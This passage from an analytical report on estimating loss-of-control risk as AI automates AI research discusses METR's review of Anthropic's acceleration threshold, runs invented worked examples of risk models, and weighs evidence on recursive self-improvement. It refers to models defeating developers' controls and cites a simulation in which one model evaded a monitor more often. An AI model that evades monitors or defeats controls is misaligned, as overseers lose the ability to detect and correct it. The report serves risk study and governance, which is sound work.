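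METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests indicated that the model could not do the research, and nobody had publicly reported it automating a key field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated to account for planned corrections, gave the same verdict on the original argument. METR advised Anthropic to improve its surveys and report more leading indicators, signs that appear before a change in pace shows up in finished models.

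The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August the clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains in capability. They could not show how close a model was to replacing Anthropic's researchers, so that judgement depended more heavily on the pace of progress. Anthropic publicly put the acceleration shown by its leading indicators at "less than a factor of 2".

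Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter piece that credits a bot as co-author, reports METR's calculation that the figures in the private version imply a factor of 1.97. That is compatible with the public version, which put the factor below two, but a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.6, and METR thought it understated the acceleration. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow about 76 times a year at a factor of 1.97 and 81 times at a factor of two, and nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell those apart. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's separate measurement of the pace at Anthropic has a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

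METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Models can cross the threshold while risk is still low, because it marks when stronger precautions should begin, before the danger is high.

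METR published its judgement nearly four months after 15 July. A company progressing at double the normal pace would make more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time. Anthropic's risk reports come every three to six months, with extra analysis when a significantly more capable or more dangerous model appears between them, and METR had unusually good access. Even so, newer models were already in use by the time METR published.

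Anthropic changed its position several times between 26 October and 10 November, mainly in documents for its planned sale of shares. In its 26 October filing, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In a 2 November amendment, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies tend to list risks generously in such filings, so this alone was modest evidence. In its 9 November safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic put the model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain.

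In a second amendment, filed the next day, Anthropic wrote that "we have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. It also removed a sentence saying that no current model exceeded the threshold.

These statements don't contradict each other. The second route depends on the rate of progress across models, and Anthropic can meet it by either observing or expecting a doubling. Counting an expected doubling makes sense for an early warning, because benchmark results reflect research that people finished months earlier, but it means Anthropic can cross the threshold based on a forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not name the future models, specify how much acceleration they will bring, or give a date. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic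 removed it to avoid helping other developers go faster. Outside estimators learn that Anthropic expects a multiplier of at least two, but very little about how confident it is.

It is also not entirely clear what the determination triggers. The rules on outside review and delay apply to a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has not said which model, if any, now counts as one. It told investors that it was still assessing the data and the implications. McCandlish had promised a fuller report on the company's position within weeks of 5 November. A week later, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's policy page or in its newsroom.

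thezvi reports that Cotra compared METR's measurements with the policy and concluded, before the second amendment, that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already looked crossed. An outsider was able to reach the same answer before the developer did, which is a point in favour of defining a threshold by pace. It would be much harder for an outsider to judge whether OpenAI's threshold of a superhuman research scientist had been crossed.

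Anthropic still decides whether its models cross its own thresholds, and it can also change those thresholds. The Next Web reports that in 2026 the company changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and then concluded that its models fell short of the new one. The change may have been an improvement, but it makes the company's ratings hard to compare over time. The Next Web also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, could have demanded an outside audit of the August report but had not.

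### Ordinary AI help and recursive self-improvement

A pace threshold does not account for how the AI systems are organised. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, addresses this in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series from late 2026. Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

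Looking at configurations would separate cases that the companies' thresholds conflate. One company might double its pace because thousands of engineers use coding assistants, while people still approve every training run. Another might progress no faster than before but let an AI system choose the experiments, train the next model and report on its safety. Anthropic's second route would apply to the first company but not the second. Its first route might not apply to the second company either, if the system can run that one process but could not replace the whole research staff. Ball's strong recursion is closer to the second case.

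For a loss-of-control estimate, the second company may well be more worrying, at least over a few months, because its staff have given up more of their ability to notice a problem. An assessor could check for this without forecasting progress, by asking which decisions still require a person, whether the AI can change its own training data or tests, and who can stop a run. The answers would belong under safeguards and opportunity. The estimate would still need a pace multiplier, because the first company's models will reach dangerous levels sooner than its old trend implies.

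## One example worked under all three treatments

All the inputs in this example are invented to show how the three treatments behave, so none of the numbers is an estimate of real risk.

The example concerns one developer over one year. Its models' propensity to undermine control is 0.05, and the chance that safeguards would fail to stop them is 0.2. The definition of loss of control fixes the size of the harm, so that factor drops out:

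Risk = capability × 0.05 × 0.2 = capability × 0.01

The list and the multiplier differ only in how they produce the capability term. The takeoff branch also changes the chance that safeguards fail.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* objects that using the same multiplication for every case obscures differences between the ways a catastrophe could happen, and that neither capability nor control has an agreed scale. This simplified example ignores both problems because its calculations need a scale.

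### Adding research skill to the list

Suppose the developer's best model scores 0.4 for hacking, 0.2 each for deception, persuasion and autonomous replication, and 0.6 for AI research. The table shows the capability term under four rules for combining the scores.

| Rule | Four direct capabilities | With AI research added |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 ÷ 4 = 0.25 | 1.6 ÷ 5 = 0.32 |
| Highest score | 0.4 | 0.6 |
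| Chance that at least one route works | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Product | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0032 | 0.0032 × 0.6 = 0.0019 |

The third rule treats the scores as independent probabilities. The chance that all four routes fail is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.31, and adding research multiplies that by 0.4.

The product falls by 40% even though the model has the same four skills as before and is also good at research. Much of the drop comes from multiplying five factors instead of four. An estimator who corrects for this by taking the geometric mean gets an increase, from 0.24 (the fourth root of 0.0032) to 0.29 (the fifth root of 0.0019).

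The average looks more reasonable, but it depends on the weights. With equal weights, research counts for a fifth of the total and the capability term is 0.32. If the estimator gives research skill half the weight, the term rises to 0.43.

Huang and colleagues avoid some of this when they score a particular scenario, because they use only the capabilities that define it instead of averaging all of them. In the example, a scenario about breaking into a monitoring system would use the hacking score of 0.4, and only a scenario about a model retraining itself would use the research score of 0.6.

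An average score of 0.32 gives 0.32 × 0.01 = 0.0032, but only if the score is the probability that the model could defeat its controls, which test scores rarely are. None of the studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed had high external validity, so we can't rely on the results to carry over to real use.

### Doubling a probability and doubling a pace

The multiplier treatment drops research from the list and needs a curve that relates progress to danger. Let x be the number of months of normal progress from now, where "normal" means the pace without AI help. The chance that models can defeat the developer's controls is then

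p(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((24 − x) ÷ 6))

This is a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off as it approaches one. The 24 is the number of months of normal progress after which the chance is one half. The 6 sets how gradual the rise is, and here the odds double about every four months. Today, at x = 0, the chance is 0.018.

After a year at the normal pace, x = 12 and the exponent is (24 − 12) ÷ 6 = 2. Since e² is about 7.39, the chance is 1 ÷ 8.39, or about 0.12.

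If AI doubles the developer's pace, an estimator who doubles the probability gets 0.24, for a risk of 0.0024. One who doubles the pace instead sets x to 24, because the developer makes two years of normal progress in one, and gets a probability of 0.50, for a risk of 0.0050. The risk at the normal pace is 0.0012.

Doubling the probability gives too low an estimate here, but too high an estimate over shorter periods. After one month it gives 0.042, while doubling the pace gives 0.025. The two methods agree at a little over four months, so an estimator who tested only that period would think doubling the probability worked.

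The gap also depends on the shape of the curve. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) calculates expected loss as a similar product, but leaves open whether one of its terms, the chance that a failure causes harm, follows a logistic, linear or threshold curve as automation increases. In this example, if the probability rose in a straight line from zero to one half over 24 months, doubling the pace would double it from 0.25 to 0.50. If the danger began abruptly at 24 months, doubling the pace would raise the probability from zero to one.

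Both risk figures use the chance at the end of the year, as if a model that became dangerous in December had been dangerous since January. Averaging the chance over the year gives 0.054 at the normal pace and 0.17 at double pace, so doubling the pace roughly triples the risk instead of quadrupling it. An estimator who cares about exposure should prefer the averages.

METR estimates a speed-up of 1.9 in Anthropic's benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. On this curve, 1.5 gives a capability term of 0.27 and 2.8 gives 0.83. Even a fairly careful measurement of pace can therefore leave the risk uncertain by a factor of three.

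### Adding a takeoff branch

The takeoff treatment uses the normal pace, with an assumed 10% chance of a takeoff during the year. If a takeoff happens, the capability term is 0.98, the value of the curve at x = 48, which represents four years of normal progress in one year. Propensity stays at 0.05, but the chance that safeguards fail rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

Risk with takeoff = 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0295

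Risk without takeoff = 0.12 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0012

Total = 0.1 × 0.0295 + 0.9 × 0.0012 = 0.0029 + 0.0011 = 0.0040

Takeoff supplies about 73% of the total, although it happens in only one case in ten.

Safeguards fail more often in this branch because overseers have less time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists operations too fast for detection and intervention among its eight hazardous states, but it gives no basis for choosing 0.6 over, say, 0.4. With 0.4, the total would be 0.0030.

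A faster takeoff would barely change the result, because the capability term is already 0.98 and cannot exceed one. The result depends far more on the chance of takeoff and on how propensity and safeguards change during it. If propensity also tripled to 0.15 during takeoff, the total would rise from 0.0040 to 0.0099.

### Using the doubled pace and the takeoff branch together

An estimator might believe both that AI has already doubled the pace and that there is a 10% chance of takeoff. The risk without takeoff is then 0.0050, and the total is

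0.9 × 0.0050 + 0.1 × 0.0295 = 0.0045 + 0.0029 = 0.0074

This is sound if the doubled pace describes only the cases without a takeoff. It counts the same speed-up twice if "double" is an average over every case, including the takeoff. Suppose a forecaster expects the pace to double on average, and takeoff means four times the normal pace. The pace without takeoff must then be lower than double:

0.9 × m + 0.1 × 4 = 2, so m = 1.78

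That amounts to about 21 months of normal progress in a year, which gives a capability term of 0.39 and a total risk of 0.0065. The double counting added about 0.001, or 15%. The error would be larger if the takeoff branch were more likely or more extreme.

A worse mistake is to fit the curve to a recent trend that already includes AI's help, and then double that trend. A developer moving at twice the normal pace would appear to be heading for x = 48 within the year, and the capability term would be 0.98 even without a takeoff.

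If the estimator responds to METR's finding by doubling the pace and also raising the chance of takeoff from 10% to 20%, the total becomes 0.0099. Raising the chance of takeoff needs its own justification, because the pace could stay doubled without accelerating further. Cotra makes this distinction when she writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds. The estimator should therefore count the doubled pace in m and use evidence that the gains compound to update the takeoff probability.

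### One month instead of one year

Over one month, x is 1 at the normal pace and 2 at double pace. The chances are 0.021 and 0.025, so doubling the pace raises the risk only from 0.00021 to 0.00025. The next table shows the same comparison over longer periods.

| Horizon | Capability term, normal pace | Capability term, double pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.021 | 0.025 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 0.047 | 0.12 | 2.5 |
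| 1 year | 0.12 | 0.50 | 4.2 |
| 2 years | 0.50 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| 3 years | 0.88 | above 0.99 | 1.1 |

The pace matters little over a month. It also matters little over three years, because by then the models will probably be able to defeat the controls at either pace. The ratio peaks at about 13 months, so the one-year example is close to where the multiplier makes the most difference. A different curve would move the peak.

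The list treatment gives 0.32 for a month, a year or a decade.

The takeoff result depends on what the estimator means by risk within a month. A 10% chance of takeoff in a year is about a 0.9% chance in a month. If the estimate includes all later harm from a takeoff that starts during the month, the total risk is 0.00047, and more than half of that comes from takeoff. If it includes only harm within the month, and the pace only quadruples for those few weeks, takeoff adds about 0.00001.

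A low risk over a short period is compatible with worry about the pace, as in METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposes regular assessments of near-term risk, but these can keep up with fast progress only if each one uses fresh tests. In the example, a developer at double pace reaches a capability term of 0.50 after a year. An assessor then relying on three-month-old tests would be measuring models from x = 18 and would report 0.27. At the normal pace, the same delay would produce 0.076 instead of 0.12, a much smaller error.

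A single release can also bring several months of progress at once. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) compares two Anthropic models released two months apart, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the later model scored about eight points higher, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. In the example, a jump of that size raises the capability term for a two-month period from 0.025 to 0.047.

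The same comparison also shows why short periods are bad for measuring the multiplier. Anthropic's figures give a speed-up of 1.86 if the change in trend starts with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it starts with Opus 4.6, the next model. Over a full year, the capability term would be 0.43 with the first value and 0.99 with the second. An estimator should be very reluctant to apply a rate from two months of data to the following twelve.

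### Which inputs move the results

One way to compare inputs is to change each by 10% and see how much the risk changes. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* uses a related measure, risk elasticity. The results below are for the multiplier treatment, starting from the normal pace.

| Change | Effect on one-month risk | Effect on one-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 months in the curve become 21.6 | +48% | +41% |
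| Pace 10% faster | +2% | +19% |
| Propensity 10% higher | +10% | +10% |
| Safeguard failure 10% higher | +10% | +10% |

Whether the pace matters therefore depends on the horizon. The models' current distance from defeating the controls matters over both periods, and more than anything else in the table. If they were 12 months of normal progress away from an even chance of defeating the controls, instead of 24, the one-month capability term would be 0.14 instead of 0.021. Capability tests can give some evidence about that distance.

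For the list, the rule for combining scores has the largest effect. Raising the research score from 0.6 to 0.66 lifts the average by 4%, while using the highest score instead of the average nearly doubles the capability term.

In the takeoff treatment, changing any one input by 10% has no dramatic effect on the total. Increasing the chance of takeoff from 10% to 11% raises the total by 7%. But people disagree about that chance by much more than a tenth. A sceptic who puts it at 1% gets a total of 0.0015, and someone who puts it at 30% gets 0.0097.

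Propensity and safeguard failure seem to have modest effects in the table because a 10% change in either changes risk by exactly 10%. But their real values are uncertain by far more than 10%, and they can differ widely between models with similar skills. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to loss-of-control failures in simulation, which they attribute to a difference in evading the monitor. If the propensity in the example were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the one-year risk at the normal pace would be 0.0048, almost as high as the risk from doubling the pace.

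## How much research automation speeds progress, and whether the gain compounds

The worked example assumed a doubled pace of research and a 10% chance of takeoff. A real estimator needs evidence for both, and that evidence should largely decide which treatment she uses. If AI speeds research only a little and the gain stays small, she loses almost nothing by keeping research skill on a list. If the gain is large but steady, a multiplier is suitable. If the gains compound, so that each improvement makes the next one come sooner, no constant multiplier will fit for long and the estimate needs a takeoff term.

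### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the size of the gain comes from one company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up its research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and the amount of code written. It also saw surveys in which Anthropic staff estimated how much AI helped them. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

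The internal scores mattered because the most capable systems were unreleased. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. They also make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old rate, which thezvi points out someone could argue from the released models alone.

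That last figure compares growth before and after October 2025 in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR's overall judgement also draws on the interviews and the other data. It is a doubling on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the present gain, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

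This was more than many specialists had expected. METR itself had reasoned that a large acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The finding deserves a little extra weight because the assessors were not confirming a view they already held.

### How firm the doubling is

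Bot Mutiny reports that METR's other reasonable analyses of the benchmark data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may be understated, which would exaggerate the change, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

On the earlier formula with equal shares, an overall pace of 1.4 requires a labour uplift of about 3.2, while a pace of 2 requires an uplift of nine. Kwa inferred an uplift close to three from code output, so a doubling of pace would require AI to help researchers much more than that.

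Some of the apparent acceleration may also come from METR's choice of baseline, which starts in March 2024, before reasoning models were common. Epoch AI found that reasoning models made a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR is therefore comparing a period that mixes the two kinds of model with one in which all the leading models reason. METR accepts a related possibility, that Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow.

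Other considerations favor a higher estimate. Some of the growth rates METR looked at had risen again recently, and the index has at times understated how much models improved at real work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes progress hard to see and could hide further acceleration as easily as distort the existing figure.

Outsiders cannot settle any of this, because Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

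I am fairly confident that progress is faster than before, probably by more than a third, and twice as fast is a reasonable central guess. A gain of around 1.1 times, the bottom of METR's range of analyses, would hardly justify abandoning a list, but few of the other observations fit a gain that small.

### How much of the gain belongs to AI

The multiplier m compares progress with and without AI help, so it is not two even if the pace has exactly doubled. If AI accounts for 80% of the added pace, progress without it would run at 1.2 times the old rate, and m would be 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

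Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration. He starts from Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 and research computing power raised to the power 0.45. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more good ideas to test, so each unit of computing power for experiments becomes more valuable and a sensible company buys more.

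With a constant price of computing power and a constant value for each unit of progress, the company's best choice is to scale up in proportion. If labour doubles, computing power for experiments doubles, and progress doubles as well:

2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2

On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of that gain and computing power 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research computing power. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because computing power for experiments can grow without final training runs growing any faster than before.

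The strength of this argument depends on whether Anthropic could get the extra chips. Chips are scarce, and any it moved to experiments had to be taken from other uses, perhaps training or serving customers. If it could not add any chips to experiments, the whole 80% should still be credited to AI. Nobody outside the company knows how it divided its computing power over the year, so the public cannot tell whether it added any.

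If the company bought more chips *because* AI had made its researchers more productive, the extra progress from those chips also counts as AI's contribution and belongs in m. Tadepalli's correction may therefore change nothing for an estimator projecting hacking skill a year ahead. But it matters a great deal for compounding, because better software lets a developer run more AI researchers on the chips it has at no extra cost, whereas running more experiments requires paying for more chips.

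Tadepalli's point also makes METR's result easier to believe. Tripling the speed of software progress takes a threefold labour uplift if experiments keep pace with labour, but a ninefold uplift if computing power is fixed and has the same exponent as labour.

### Code output and staff reports

Kwa's July note estimated a labour uplift of about 2.8 from an eightfold rise in code. It is the best public attempt to estimate labour uplift without asking people how productive they feel. Its most useful result is that the estimate hardly depends on whether coding and the rest of a researcher's job can substitute for each other.

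If coding and other research work substitute poorly for each other, researchers put the time they save into other work, so code output rises eightfold only if AI makes coding much faster. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, Kwa calculates that coding would have to be 23 times as fast and would take up only 17% of researchers' time, giving an uplift of 2.75. If the two substitute well, with an elasticity of three, researchers would shift their time into coding, which would need to be only about four times as fast, and the uplift is 3.07. Other work can't be a strict bottleneck, because code output could then have at most doubled.

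The estimate depends much more on whether the new code is worth as much as the old. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Using a middle value for that effect and assuming that AI helps less with high-stakes code lowers the uplift to around two. Kwa also mentions code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. His own central estimate is about 2.5.

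Staff reports are much higher. The median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 survey was a factor of four. By October, people using the most capable internal model said in interviews and informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Redwood Research criticized the spring survey because Anthropic had not published the question or how long people spent answering it, and the informal October polls, taken on a messaging system, are probably no better. If staff exaggerated in October by the same proportion as in spring, when they reported four and Kwa's estimate was 2.5, the October figure should be about 7.5. That is still within the range of four to nine that Cotra worked out from the pace of progress, but both estimates are too rough for the agreement to mean much.

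### When a gain feeds on itself

None of this shows whether the gains compound. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI alone is enough to speed up progress while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

Their basic model has two feedback loops. In one, existing discoveries make the next discovery easier or harder. In the other, which they call the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of its links, where each link is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They rearrange the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration into three factors whose product must exceed one. In this report's terms:

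Feedback strength = r × (research effort gained per gain in capability) × (capability gained per gain in software efficiency)

If AI does all the research and experiments don't constrain it, doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. The last two factors then multiply to one, and the condition becomes r > 1, as in the derivation for the takeoff term. Otherwise, the second factor is smaller, because people or chips still do part of the work.

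Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. Based on the uplift engineers report, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", although the gain per point appears to be rising.

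Because ideas get harder to find, research productivity has to rise by about 15% with every point to keep the pace constant. Over ten points, that compounds to about a fourfold rise. At 9% a point, AI provides a factor of about 2.4, and the company has to get the remaining factor of 1.7 by hiring people and buying chips.

Dividing nine by fifteen gives a feedback strength of about 0.6. Even a loop this weak can speed up progress a lot. Suppose growth in staff and computing power would by itself produce one unit of software progress a year. Feedback from that unit adds another 0.6 units, which add a further 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5 units.

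| Feedback strength | Long-run pace of software progress, compared with no feedback | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | List |
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | List or multiplier |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times | Multiplier |
| 0.8 | 5 times | Multiplier |
| 1 or more | No steady pace | Takeoff term |

This calculation extends the model and is not published by Cunningham and colleagues. It assumes that the loop's strength stays constant and that staff and chips keep growing at their old rates. The result makes it harder to read METR's finding as the start of a takeoff, because a loop well below the threshold would eventually produce roughly the software speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times that Cotra infers from METR's doubling.

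It is not very comforting either, because the company would take time to reach the faster steady pace, quite possibly a year or more, and progress would accelerate throughout that period, as it would at the start of a takeoff. The speed-up also rises faster towards the bottom of the table, so an estimator who cannot tell 0.6 from 0.8 does not know whether the speed-up is 2.5 or five.

The newer reports from Anthropic don't clearly raise the estimated return above 9%. The figures staff reported tripled between March and October. In one calculation, which places the change of trend at Opus 4.5, *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a recent pace of 28.8 index points a year, or about 17 points in seven months. Tripling over 17 points is a return of about 7% a point. This is only a rough check, because the surveys asked different people about different models. If self-reports run high,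 as they have before, the true return is lower still. It may soon be higher, though, if AI help is spreading from coding to other parts of research.

thezvi draws a more alarming conclusion from METR's report, that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away with no clear bottleneck in sight. METR's own wording is more careful. It found no sign of strong diminishing returns and sees a "significant risk" that further progress could bring even faster acceleration, while admitting that it may have missed important bottlenecks. Cunningham is also a METR researcher, so this disagreement about how to read the evidence runs through one organisation.

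### Estimates of r and the supply of computing power

The same model gives a simple way to measure r. While progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues collect published estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth, which range widely. They also cite estimates that staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold.

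If staff grows 2.5-fold a year and people and chips are weighted equally, research effort grows about 2.9-fold a year. The table shows the r implied by each estimate of algorithmic progress. Pretraining is the long initial stage of training on general data.

| Estimate of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.9 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.0 |
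| 3.5 times (all of training) | 1.2 |
| 10 times (all of training) | 2.2 |

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of one, and a change in how researchers measure algorithmic progress is enough to move an estimate from one side to the other. The lower estimates are probably too low for this purpose because they leave out improvements made after pretraining, which have been a large part of recent progress. The tenfold figure is the most recent. Estimates of the computing power used for models released since 2024 are uncertain, and any error in them directly affects the estimate of r.

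Only the highest estimate passes the stricter test of r above two, which applies when the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, and it barely passes. The supply of computing power for experiments is therefore at least as important as r, and specialists disagree about how much a shortage would matter. Davidson, according to Tom's Hardware, thinks a shortage might not hold back a software-driven takeoff until it was well advanced. Epoch AI replies that if computing power and thinking are complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other, acceleration from software alone stalls when computing power runs short.

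Neither side has a decisive measurement. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labour and experiments substitute for each other from changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the result as inconclusive. METR found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments over the next 12 months. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Anthropic can also keep buying chips, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if chip purchases stopped, which is the case that Davidson and Epoch AI are arguing about.

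By one estimate, OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A developer with that split can't free up much more computing power for experiments by making its final runs smaller.

Money can relieve the shortage through a slower loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but leave it out of their calibration, partly because they expect it to be slower. Revenue is an unreliable guide to the loop's strength. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows combined revenue at leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so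 the total's growth speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth does.

The loop also affects what the multiplier measures. Kwa calculates that if computing power grew eightfold over two years while labour uplift reached 3.5, research would be 5.1 times as fast by the time AI's own contribution was twofold. That is a frightening pace for safety staff, but most of the speedup would come from added computing power.

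### Engineering and judgement

Gains from AI research automation can compound only if AI improves the parts of research that limit overall progress. METR heard that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. Researchers described only "signs of life" that fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training might come soon. Anthropic had written in April that the gains were concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. Judgement is harder to train because it can't be checked automatically.

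In its automation index, by contrast, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. thezvi reports an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and automation would be nearly complete by the end of that year. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the percentages are uncertain, but rating error is unlikely to explain all of such a steep rise.

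Research speed doesn't rise in proportion to the share of work AI does. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went at its old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. At 75% it would be four times as fast, and at 90% ten times. AI also helps with the work it doesn't lead, so the true gain is larger at every point. On this arithmetic, most of the acceleration comes near the end of the trend, where extrapolation is least reliable and the remaining tasks are likely to be those agents are worst at.

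Cunningham and colleagues describe how gains are limited when AI gets very good at only some tasks. Suppose a training run divides its computing power equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8 times, and making it infinitely efficient only doubles it. Some processes also have a natural ceiling. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double. The researchers expect "growth spurts," in which progress meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration only temporarily.

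They think AI is likely to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where they take many, such as designing a new model architecture. This complicates the takeoff term, because an estimator who sees the feedback strength stay above one for six months still can't conclude that a takeoff has begun.

In another version of their model, only the abilities needed to improve algorithms contribute to the feedback loop. AI research could then speed up sharply while many other skills improve at their old rate, which is another reason to use separate multipliers for different capabilities.

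### Measurements that would tell the cases apart

The multiplier fits present evidence best for the next year. The gain is probably too large for a list, and the measured feedback is too weak for a takeoff, but the margin shouldn't be relied on for long. There is good reason to add a takeoff branch to estimates covering several years, since the return per index point appears to be rising towards the threshold.

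More benchmark scores would do little to narrow this down, and other measurements would help more. The confidence interval on a year of Anthropic's data runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a rise in the pace from 2 to 2.5 would be hard to distinguish from noise.

| Measurement | If the gain is steady | If it compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity gained per index point | Stays below the threshold, now about 15% | Passes the threshold and stays above it |
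| Pace while staff and computing power grow at an unchanged rate | Rises, then levels off | Keeps rising |
| Kinds of algorithm that AI improves | Mostly those that are cheap to check | Also architectures and other choices that are expensive to check |
| Human hours needed per unit of progress | Fall, then stop falling | Keep falling |

The second row is the most direct test and the easiest to get wrong, because companies rarely hold the growth of their inputs steady. If a developer doubles its spending on chips in the same year that AI improves, the results show the combined effect of both changes. Anthropic's 2026 results have this problem, and Tadepalli's dispute with METR stems from it. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they split research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI for research, and what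 share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much computing power developers use to run AI for research.

Randomized experiments would give better evidence than trends. Randomly deciding which developers may use AI no longer works well. Kwa reports that METR couldn't run such a trial because developers so strongly preferred to use AI. A company could still give randomly chosen research teams extra computing power for experiments and compare their progress with other teams'. A large difference would mean that computing power for experiments tightly limits progress, making a software-only takeoff less likely. The comparison would have to run for months, and managers would dislike it.

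Researchers outside the companies can partly check whether AI is speeding up research. In August 2026, METR researchers used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether AI had raised the rate of discovery over time. Discoveries are harder to train for than benchmark scores, but a sudden run of them can also come from AI working through a backlog of easy problems.

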